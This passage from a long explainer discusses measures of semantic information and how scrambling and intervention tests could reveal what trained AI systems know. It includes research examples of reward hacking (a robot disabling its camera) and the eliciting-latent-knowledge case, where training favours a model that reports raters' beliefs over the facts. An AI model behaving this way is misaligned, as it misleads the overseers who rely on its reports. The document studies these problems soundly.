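Information can also make a system worse off. Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated a second agent that, like the first, knows exactly where the food is, but moves away from it. Using entropy to measure viability, they found that the value of the information was 22.1 bits for the agent that sought food and −13.7 bits for the agent that avoided it. The amount of semantic information was 1.37 bits for both agents, because the amount includes every bit that affects viability, whether it raises or lowers it.

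*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) compares two controllers that had to match a random yes-or-no signal. In both, the signal passed through a sensor, an internal link and an actuator, with error rates of 10, 5 and 10 per cent. The first controller acted on the signal it received, and the second did the opposite. The same amount of information passed through each stage in both controllers, yet the first succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time and the second only 21.2 per cent. A controller that acted at random succeeded half the time. The information therefore raised the first controller's success rate by 28.8 percentage points and lowered the second's by the same amount, a difference that a measure of information flow alone would miss.

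LuValle and colleagues also prove that a controller of this kind can't beat chance unless some information gets through every stage. A success rate of 78.8 per cent requires at least 0.25 bits at each stage. The proof assumes that the signal is unpredictable, that it can reach the outcome only through the controller, and that no fixed response does better than chance. It therefore doesn't apply to a doorstop, or to an organism in perfectly uniform surroundings, which can do well without information because one fixed response is good enough.

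Information can harm a system without being false, though Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat negative value as a way for information to "misrepresent" the world. An agent that avoids food has accurate information about where the food is but suffers because of how it responds. A bird that remembers the wrong site, by contrast, responds sensibly to a mistaken memory.

Another of their suggestions deals with error better. An experimenter could search for the starting conditions under which a system would benefit most from its information, and interpret its states by those conditions. The hatchling turtles would benefit most on a dark beach, so the state caused by bright light would mean that the sea is ahead, and on the lit beach that state would be false. The same interpretation would apply to a turtle with no ancestors, whose states a theory based on past selection cannot interpret this way.

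The same interpretation would change how we judge the agent that avoids food. Its behaviour would suit a world in which its internal "target" marked the end of the row opposite the food. It would then be responding sensibly to a false belief rather than badly to a true one. The suggestion is promising, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave it for future work, and the search for a suitable world might settle on one that has never existed.

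### Knowledge that makes no difference

Scrambling can also fail to detect knowledge when a system has more than one way to survive. Suppose a bird has hidden food at one of four sites in the east and one of four sites in the west, and remembers both, so its memory holds 4 bits. It tries the eastern site first, then the western one if it finds nothing. It survives with probability 0.9 if it finds either store and 0.3 if it finds neither.

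If an experimenter scrambles only one of the two memories, the bird still finds the other store, and its chance of survival remains 0.9. Scrambling both lowers it to 0.56. An experimenter who scrambled one memory at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the bird needed neither. By the definition, the bird has 2 bits of semantic information, but these could be the 2 bits about the eastern store or the 2 about the western store. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that such cases may have several optimal scramblings, each with its own semantic content.

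Flint's test in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* uses a similar intervention. An experimenter lets an agent learn in one environment, then moves it without warning to another. The experimenter compares its performance there with how it would have performed had it been there from the start. The more its performance systematically suffers across many such moves, the more knowledge it had accumulated about the first environment.

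The first bird has one store and four possible sites. If the experimenter moves it to a forest where the food is at a different site, it survives with probability 0.3. It would have survived with probability 0.9 if it had been in that forest from the start, so the loss is 0.6. Full scrambling gave a loss of only 0.45 because a random pairing leaves the bird's memory correct one time in four.

Flint's test doesn't require survival to be at stake, so it applies to a go-kart taking corners as well as a bird surviving the winter. It also shows how knowledge can make a system more likely to fail. In one of Flint's examples, a computer has only enough power to send a single transmission to a satellite. As it narrows down the satellite's position, it becomes more likely to succeed if the satellite is where the evidence indicates, but more likely to fail if the satellite is anywhere else. The test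 underestimates the knowledge of an agent that checks before it acts, because a kart that remembered the track perfectly but also looked carefully at each bend would perform almost as well when the track changed.

Flint's own counterexample is the ship that sinks while its accurate map goes unused. Nothing the ship does depends on the map, so moving the ship to another coast would not reveal that the crew had learned anything. Scrambling the map would not affect the ship's survival either.

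The viability method can do better if the experimenter applies it to a whole fleet. Suppose that most ships get home and later use their maps to avoid rocks. Scrambling all the maps would then cause some ships to sink, so the maps contain semantic information. The map on the ship that sank has the same semantic content as an identical map on a ship that returned. This fits the ordinary view that the crew had learned something useful but was unlucky. Considering the fleet doesn't help if every ship sinks before using its map. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the essay, suggests that people call such a map knowledge because they expect others to be able to read it. If so, they are judging the map by what readers could do with it rather than by what it did for the ship.

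### Choices left to the observer

The results depend on where the experimenter draws the line between system and environment. Exo-Daisy World has only four variables, but Sowinski and colleagues count 14 ways to divide them. The results also depend on the timescale. A bird's memory has value only over intermediate periods, because a well-fed bird can survive for an hour without it, and after a century the bird will be dead whether or not its memory was accurate.

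Later papers describe viability as intrinsic to a system. Bartlett and colleagues, for example, call it an emergent property of how an agent and its environment interact. Kolchinsky and Wolpert are more cautious and say that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". They still think it is less arbitrary than an ordinary goal, because it should apply to any physical system and because a system usually has to exist to achieve anything else.

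Researchers can choose a measure of viability that has little to do with survival. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) proposes to measure the viability of a molecular communication system by its *channel capacity*, the most information it can carry. A channel does not sustain itself by having a high capacity, though capacity may be a sensible target for an engineer. The result would show which information matters for the engineer's purpose, and the same method would work for any other purpose.

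Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that an experimenter could make these choices more objective by searching for the boundary and timescale that give the most semantic information. They hope this search could identify agents automatically. It would also have to avoid selecting cases like the granite and limestone, which match their environment well only because the mismatches have disappeared.

### Comparing futures instead of survival

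*Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) removes the choice of viability function by comparing everything that might happen with and without the information. In one of Bartlett's examples, something scrambles the Buddha's early insights and he grows up to be an ordinary prince. He might live just as long, but the history of the world would be very different. Bartlett also wants a measure that applies to systems with no obvious viability, such as neural networks.

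He starts with the probabilities of the system's possible final states, *p*, and the probabilities after scrambling, *p̂*. He measures the difference between them with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which is the average of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, one from each distribution to the midpoint between them. Dividing by the number of bits scrambled gives the *causal leverage density*:

*χ* = *D*(*p*, *p̂*) / bits scrambled

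For the bird with four sites, the chance of survival is 0.9 with its memory and 0.45 without it. If the only final states are alive and dead, the divergence is 0.179 bits. Scrambling destroyed 2 bits, so the causal leverage density is 0.089.

The divergence is the same in both directions, so the measure cannot distinguish helpful from harmful information. A bird that survived with probability 0.45 with its memory intact and 0.9 with its memory scrambled would also score 0.089.

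The measure can also give a high score to information that does nothing. Suppose a stone has one of two possible scratches, and an experimenter replaces that scratch with one of the two at random. A year later the stone still has the new scratch. If the scratch is part of the final state, the divergence is 0.311 bits for 1 bit scrambled, more than three times the bird's score. The experimenter can avoid this by leaving the scrambled variables out of the comparison, as the bird calculation did by counting only life and death. But the experimenter then has to decide which consequences to count, which the viability function used to determine.

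## Applying persistence tests to trained AI systems

An experimenter can test whether birds' survival depends on their memories by counting the birds alive in spring. With a trained AI system, it is less clear what to count. A *large language model* predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, can sit on a disk for years, while its *activations*, the numbers it calculates from a particular text, may last a few seconds. Developers also run models as agents that keep notes and operate software, and they continue a line of models by replacing each one with a successor.

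### What persists

Any of these could be the thing whose persistence matters. The table's entries are inferences from how developers build and run such systems, not experimental results.

| What might persist | Boundary | Steady state | Loop through the world | Cost of scrambling its information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights during training | Training examples on the way in, often nothing on the way out | Possible, but developers usually stop first | None with a fixed set of texts | More errors, but the weights still exist |
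| Fixed weights in use | The text that goes in and comes out | Trivial, since the weights never change | Each output joins the next input | Worse answers, but the file is unharmed |
| A running agent with memory and tools | Commands, results and messages | Possible in repetitive tasks | Yes, often within seconds | Failed tasks; the run ends only if somebody has set that condition |
| A line of models | Unclear, since it includes the developer's decisions | None, since each generation differs | Yes, over months or years | Possibly the end of the line |

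Training measures a model's errors on a random batch of text, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced them. The random choice of batch adds noise, so the weights move partly regularly and partly at random, much as in Friston's equations. Suppose someone swaps the texts of a model trained on French and a model trained on Finnish. Both make far more errors, but neither set of weights is closer to ceasing to exist. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's original definition, the weights therefore have almost no semantic information, however much the models have learned, like the rocks that someone moved between fields.

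A trained model running with fixed weights has an unusually clean boundary. Its activations depend only on the weights and the text so far, so for a given set of weights, the text history accounts for all the information the activations share with the outside world. But the weights also contain a great deal of information about the world that the conversation never mentions, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The proof that inside and outside are independent given the blanket's history assumes that this independence holds at the start, and training has already broken that assumption. Extending the history back through the training data can restore it.

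The boundary also affects what counts as the same system. Beck and Ramstead classify objects by how their boundaries behave over time, which they note makes an object's type specific to its environment. The same weights would then be one type of object when used to answer customers' questions and another when used to operate a programmer's computer.

Researchers have begun to measure whether a running agent reaches a steady state. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave three models a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. Each model made 20,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five different valid words. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13 and ended up alternating between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE".

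GPT-5 Nano produced 645 words, enough to test for detailed balance, in which each change is as frequent as its reverse. Under detailed balance, multiplying the probabilities of the steps around any loop of three words gives the same result in both directions. The results matched, within measurement error, for the 140 loops that Song and colleagues could test. A second agent, which searched for formulas to fit data, made 50,228 moves among 7,484 states. The logarithms of the ratios between its forward and backward rates correlated at 0.92 with the values expected under detailed balance.

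The evidence for detailed balance is weaker than it looks. The test included only loops in which the model had made every step in both directions, which excluded one-way cycles, the clearest violations. For the second agent, the researchers estimated the expected values from the same moves they then used to test them. Even if detailed balance holds, it is a mark of equilibrium, and organisms stay far from equilibrium, so in this respect the agents resemble a bead on a spring more than a cell. The agents also kept running regardless of how well they did, because the researchers had set the number of attempts.

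An agent that writes software depends more on its notes. If someone swapped the notes of two such agents working on different programs, both would probably fail at their tasks, but neither would stop running unless its operator had set it to stop on failure. A line of models comes closest to depending on its information to continue existing. If each new model had information suited to some other product, customers would leave and the developer might abandon the line. But a line continues only through the decisions of staff and customers, so it is hard to say where it ends and its environment begins.

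### Language models as active inference agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models fit the theory of active inference, except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the effects of their actions. On this account, training corresponds to perception. The training text is the sensory input, and training reduces the error in the model's predictions. The text a model produces in use corresponds to the active states of a Markov blanket. It changes the world when people publish it, follow its advice, pass it to other software or come to think differently because of it. Some of these changes later appear in the text that trains another model.

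Trained AI systems lack the fast feedback a person gets from moving a hand and seeing it move at once. According to Kulveit and colleagues, developers in 2023 trained a new generation of a model about once a year, and what the old model had done in use had little effect on the new one's training. A model that searches the web receives some results of its actions, but these do not change its weights.

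They foresaw three ways to close the loop, in order of increasing speed:

- Developers train the next model on text from the web that includes the last model's outputs.
- Developers collect users' conversations with a model and use them to adjust its successors.
- A model's weights change continuously in response to its own outputs and users' replies.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a tighter loop to make models more aware of themselves. They compare a model to a person watching feeds from dozens of security cameras, who can wave a hand to find out which feed shows them. They also expect a tighter loop to give models a drive to change the world to match their predictions.

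The comparison helps explain why models sometimes *hallucinate*, or present false statements as fact. Training texts come from many times, places and speakers, and a sentence about a drawn sword might continue a history, a fantasy novel or an account of a video game. A system that has to predict such text needs to represent many imaginary worlds.

But calling outputs "active states" does not show that a model satisfies the independence conditions or has a steady state, and Kulveit and colleagues do not test for either. The predicted drive to make the world more predictable also seems to need a further assumption. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to fit text that already exists, and does not reward a model for making that text easier to predict. Such a drive could arise if developers trained models on the consequences of the models' own actions, or selected models by how well they predicted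 text that the models had influenced.

A purely predictive system would also need a source of preferences. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, Kulveit explained that an active inference system would by default try to make its surroundings more predictable, which would not necessarily benefit it. The usual answer is that evolution has built in some predictions that experience cannot revise, such as a prediction of normal body temperature.

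*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) draws a similar contrast. A language model's predictions follow the preceding text and the statistics of language, whereas an organism's predictions must also keep its future sensations within the range typical of its steady state. Large prediction errors may mean that an organism is in danger, but for a language model they may only mean that the input text is unusual.

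### Whether a simulated agent has motives of its own

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that no change to a digital agent's goals would give it motives like an organism's. He accepts that digital systems can have knowledge in a broad sense, because any lasting trace can encode information if something can decode it. But he thinks motivation has to come from within the physical system. In a living thing, random variation in the parts affects what the whole organism believes and does. Engineers design digital computers to suppress such variation, so a transistor's exact voltage doesn't matter as long as it counts as a 0 or a 1. A simulated agent's behavior therefore comes from its program and not from the physical tendencies of the machine.

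His analogy is a sign made of flaming letters. The message depends on where somebody lets the fire burn, and would be the same if light bulbs replaced the flames.

Kiefer thinks this explains *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well in a way its designer did not intend. A cleaning robot that loses points for every mess it sees might switch off its camera. People do something similar when they take addictive drugs, but they can also come to reject the habit and change what they want. He argues that a simulated agent has no grounds for departing from its reward.

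On Kiefer's view, programming an AI system to keep itself intact would not make it care about lasting, because the new goal would be one more piece of code whose effect depends on how the rest of the program interprets it. This matters for a criterion for knowledge based on survival, because an engineer could build an agent that avoided its own shutdown and used its information to last, yet still did not care about lasting.

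The argument is more persuasive about the suppression of noise than about its importance. Organisms may well exploit random variation, but that doesn't show that their motives come from it. Kiefer's idea of life is also so broad that it counts a fire as a minimal form of life, and he accepts that it makes plankton "deeply aligned" with human beings. His argument is about motivation. If he is right, a digital system could know things without wanting anything, and studying its survival would be the wrong way to find out what it knows.

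Ma and Kanai offer a partial counterargument. They point out that many incompatible descriptions can fit a single sequence of voltages, but far fewer fit a mechanism's responses to all the changes an experimenter could make. Their subject is consciousness, but the same reasoning seems to apply to knowledge. Whether one activation alters later ones is a fact about the machine, even if engineers worked hard to keep out the noise.

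Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, place the difference between organisms and current AI in how they are built. They describe tadpoles with eyes that experimenters had grown on their tails. The eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpoles could learn from what they saw. Pezzulo and Levin attribute this flexibility to active parts that solve problems of their own and continually reconstruct the body's abilities. This is a stronger contrast than the slow feedback that Kulveit and colleagues identify, since a developer could speed up a model's feedback without giving it such parts. Still, Pezzulo and Levin see intelligence as a continuum and propose ways to build their principles into machines.

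### Low error in place of survival

If survival does not suit trained networks, an experimenter could measure success at the task instead. For a language model, the natural choice is the *training loss*, which is the average surprisal of the next token:

loss = average of −ln *q*(next token | text so far)

Here *q* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The average surprisal equals the unavoidable uncertainty of the text plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the real probabilities from the model's. Training lowers the divergence. Under the free energy principle, organisms *behave as if* they kept their surprisal low, whereas developers deliberately lower a model's surprisal and can see the result on a graph.

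The scrambling method needs little change for a trained language model. Suppose that at a certain point in a large set of stories, the next word is "wet" in half of them and "dry" in the other half. One of the model's internal states indicates which word will follow and is right four times in five. The model gives the indicated word a probability of 80 per cent, so its average loss is 0.500 nats. If an experimenter scrambles the state across stories, the model still gives the indicated word 80 per cent, but the state is now right only half the time. The loss rises to 0.916 nats, so the state is worth 0.416 nats per word.

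The 0.416-nat increase in loss is larger than the state's mutual information with the next word, which is 0.193 nats. The other 0.223 nats arise because the model still relies on a state that is no longer reliable. If the experimenter had blocked the state and fixed the prediction at 50/50, the loss would have risen to 0.693 nats, an increase equal to the mutual information. Published experiments that remove information can therefore give different figures from those that swap it, even for the same state.

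Persistence tests are much easier to run on trained networks than on living things. An experimenter can run a network on the same text with and without an alteration, and can repeat the comparison thousands of times without waiting to see whether an organism dies. Partial scrambling is also feasible, since software can set each activation exactly.

Using training loss in place of survival removes the reason for choosing survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a measure that did not depend on a goal imposed from outside, and a training loss is such a goal. If an experimenter measures a model's loss on French prose and then on records of chess games, different internal states will count as meaningful, although the weights are the same. If a developer then trains the model to please users, that objective will pick out yet another set of states.

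Using active inference does not automatically make an agent's goals its own. Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, proposes it as a way to free AI agents from rewards that people design. But Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, observes that the preferred outcomes in active inference simulations work in practice much like an ad hoc reward, even though the theory describes them as built into the agent. He adds that the theory does not strictly require a separate list of preferences, since the agent's predictive model can also supply them. Somebody still has to build or train that model.

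A bird that fails to eat will die regardless of anyone's judgment, whereas a model with a high loss is unharmed until somebody decides to replace it. This difference remains even though, as a defender of the substitute could argue, organisms did not choose their goals either, since natural selection shaped them. Robots are an intermediate case. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) recommends active inference for machines that have to keep working as their power supply fluctuates. A robot that has to find its own charger would be worse off if its map were scrambled, even if nobody was measuring its performance. However, the paper's case is theoretical, and it reports no comparisons with other methods.

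### Reading a state and altering it

Researchers already distinguish between information that is present in a trained network and information that affects its output. They detect what is present with a *probe*, usually a simple formula fitted to the network's activations to recover some fact, such as whether a statement is true. To find out which information affects the output, they alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

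The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives two reasons why an accurate probe is not enough. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the target, as rare words do with certain parts of speech, or the rest of the network may never use the information the probe recovers.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between what probes could decode and what affected the answer in networks that count the objects in an image. These networks divide the image into patches and process them through a series of layers, while a separate summary unit gathers information for the answer. In the middle layers, altering the patches that contained objects changed the count, although probes could recover the count from those patches only weakly. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but altering the patches had no effect, apparently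 because the network was no longer passing information from them to the summary unit.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that a single probe relied on with those that affected the model's answers. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements with instructions to answer deceptively, and examined a probe that other researchers had designed to detect truth. They used a second network to split the model's activations into 16,384 features, then ranked these by how strongly the probe's formula drew on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in them. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared on both lists.

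They then removed groups of features. Removing up to 54 features that appeared on both lists flipped as many as 27 per cent of the answers. Features that only the probe drew on flipped 6 per cent, and random features 1 per cent. The contrast shrank when the researchers repeated the test:

| Features removed | Answers flipped, average of five repeats | Answers flipped, with rankings from other statements |
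|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| On the probe's list only | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The first group had an advantage because the researchers selected it partly for its estimated influence on the answer. The "probe-only" features also affected answers, flipping more than eight times as many as random features did in the last column. This small study of one probe still shows that a probe's formula is a poor guide to which features matter most, and that influence on an answer is different from honesty. In one test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, so it biased the model towards "False" without making it more truthful.

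### Belief states that a network uses

Experiments with artificial data come closer to the free energy principle, because the correct belief is known exactly. A *hidden Markov model* is a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a running posterior over the hidden states, which researchers call the *belief state*. If *η* is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other one while emitting token *x*, then

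new belief = *η T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of its entries)

A belief state can contain more than the odds for the next token, because two histories may give the same odds for the next token but different odds for the token after that.

In 2024, Shai and others reported that small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, encode these belief states when trained on such processes. A linear formula could recover the beliefs from the networks' activations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) notes that this work did not test whether the networks used the beliefs. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) requires such a test. It accepts a proposed set of internal states only if they predict how the network moves between states on new data and if altering them changes the output in the expected way.

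*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether belief states could be decoded from six ordinary language models, and whether the models used them. None of the six had been trained on data from hidden Markov models. Each read 20,000 tokens, written as letters, from each of 40 hidden Markov models and had to infer the pattern while reading. Probes recovered the belief states from the last 5,000 positions, accounting for 83 to 99 per cent of the variation at the best layer. Probes fitted to shuffled or random beliefs accounted for almost none.

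The researchers then altered the part of the activations that the probes had identified. The models predicted about as well as before when the appropriate belief was written in, but much worse when an unrelated belief was. This is close to the scrambling test, except that it measures prediction accuracy instead of survival. These networks also appear to hold something close to the exact posterior and to use it, which the history-based derivation could not guarantee.

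Balcells and colleagues fitted each probe to only 1,000 positions. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the six models, each position has 4,096 activations, so many different formulas could have fitted those positions perfectly. *Pretty Linear Liars* found that probes of this type, fitted without any penalty for large coefficients, could recover a quantity while pointing in a direction that had little of the expected effect when altered. In a small transformer, this happened even when the probe was fitted to every possible example. Altering the whole region that the probes identified did affect predictions in the six language models, so the main uncertainty is which directions within that region the models use.

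*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a more demanding test with transformers that predict the behaviour of interacting agents. The activations contained a separate belief about each agent. The experimenters replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced, and the network's predictions then fit that history almost as well as its normal predictions fit the real one. When they mixed the old and new beliefs in varying proportions, the predictions changed accordingly, which suggests that the network had learned a general rule connecting beliefs to predictions.

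After such a swap, the network's states encode a false belief about what happened, and its predictions follow that belief. These states therefore meet both parts of the rough definition of genuine knowledge, since the network uses them and they can be mistaken. But the experimenters could tell what the states were about because they had written the process that generated the data, and nobody has a comparable specification of the world described in an ordinary language model's training text.

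Altering a model can also mislead researchers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examined a common technique in which researchers steer a model towards a task by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. The additions that worked were tens of times larger than the change that occurs naturally when the model reads a correct prompt. Inserting the natural activations at the same place had almost no effect. A large enough addition may therefore create a behaviour without revealing how the model normally produces it.

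In the same work, the results were more positive for models that tracked a changing state through a series of moves. When the experimenters overwrote the recorded state, the effect depended on the next move, as the task's rules required. If the criterion is whether a system uses its recorded state, this is better evidence than the effect of a large disturbance, and replacing one naturally occurring state with another is a better test than deleting it.

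### Three test cases

These experiments make it possible to judge a criterion that counts a state as knowledge if scrambling it would reduce survival or, failing that, performance. None of the experiments tested such a criterion, so the conclusions about the following cases are inferences.

A model may hold information that it never uses. In the counting networks, the patches in the final layer contained the count, but altering them made no difference. By the criterion, then, those patches don't carry knowledge, just as the go-kart that records the track but doesn't steer by the recordings doesn't know the track. This seems right for a network that only counts.

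The conclusion is less secure for a general-purpose model. Balcells and colleagues trained a separate readout on the activations of their language models, and it usually predicted the next token better than the models' own outputs did. The models therefore held information that their outputs did not fully reflect, and that information might have affected their outputs on other text. A fair test would have to cover all the situations in which the information might matter. A network may also hold a second copy of the information, so disrupting one copy may have no effect. A clear effect is therefore good evidence that a model uses a piece of information, but the absence of an effect is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

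A false belief can help a model score well. Suppose a medical exam has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on five of them. A model with correct beliefs on every question scores 95, and one that has learned the key's errors scores 100. If an experimenter replaced the second model's five false beliefs with true ones, its score would fall to 95. These states therefore matter under the criterion, as they should, but the criterion gives no reason to call them false. An observer could equally interpret them as true beliefs about what the key says.

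Performance on other tasks might help decide between the two readings. If the same internal states also led the model to recommend the wrong dose to a patient, it would be natural to say that it was mistaken about the drug. If it answered correctly everywhere except in the examination, it would be more natural to say that it knew the answer key. One score is not enough to decide, and neither is survival, since a monkey that dives for cover too often may outlive one with more accurate beliefs about eagles.

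The third case comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. Developers train a model to answer questions about what has happened, and human raters who see only camera footage judge its answers. When the raters are right, the model earns a reward either for answering honestly or for predicting what they believe, but when they are wrong, only the prediction earns one.

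Suppose a thief has tampered with the camera in 50 of 1,000 scenes, and the raters miss 20 of these cases. An honest model that detects every case agrees with the raters in 980 scenes. A model that predicts what the raters will say agrees with them in all 1,000, so training favours it.

The criterion produces an even stranger result for the honest model. If an experimenter scrambles only the information that separates the 20 hidden cases from the 950 scenes without tampering, the model still reports tampering in 20 of these 970 scenes, but those 20 are now random.

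| How the experimenter scores the honest model | Before scrambling | After scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the raters | 980 | 980 |
| Agreement with the facts | 1,000 | About 961 |

The raters think nothing is wrong in any of the 970 scenes, so they reject 20 reports whether or not the information about hidden tampering is scrambled. That information is therefore worthless by their score, even though scrambling it causes about 39 errors when the reports are checked against the facts. The model's internal states and answers are the same under both scores, and only someone who already knew about the hidden cases could calculate the score based on the facts. If a line of models survives by pleasing its raters or customers, measuring survival gives the same result as the raters' score.

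Altering internal states could still help answer the narrower question of whether a model is reporting on the camera or on its raters' beliefs. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) used swaps of internal states between texts to trace how a language model tracks story characters' beliefs. If a model also tracked its raters' beliefs, an experimenter could alter that state, then separately alter the one that tracks tampering, and see which of them the model's answer followed. This test would not require a measure of survival or success.

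Finding the right state to alter is difficult because developers can label only the cases that people understand, such as the 30 in which the raters noticed the tampering. On those cases and the scenes without tampering, a state that indicates whether someone has tampered with the camera matches the labels as well as one that indicates whether people would notice tampering.
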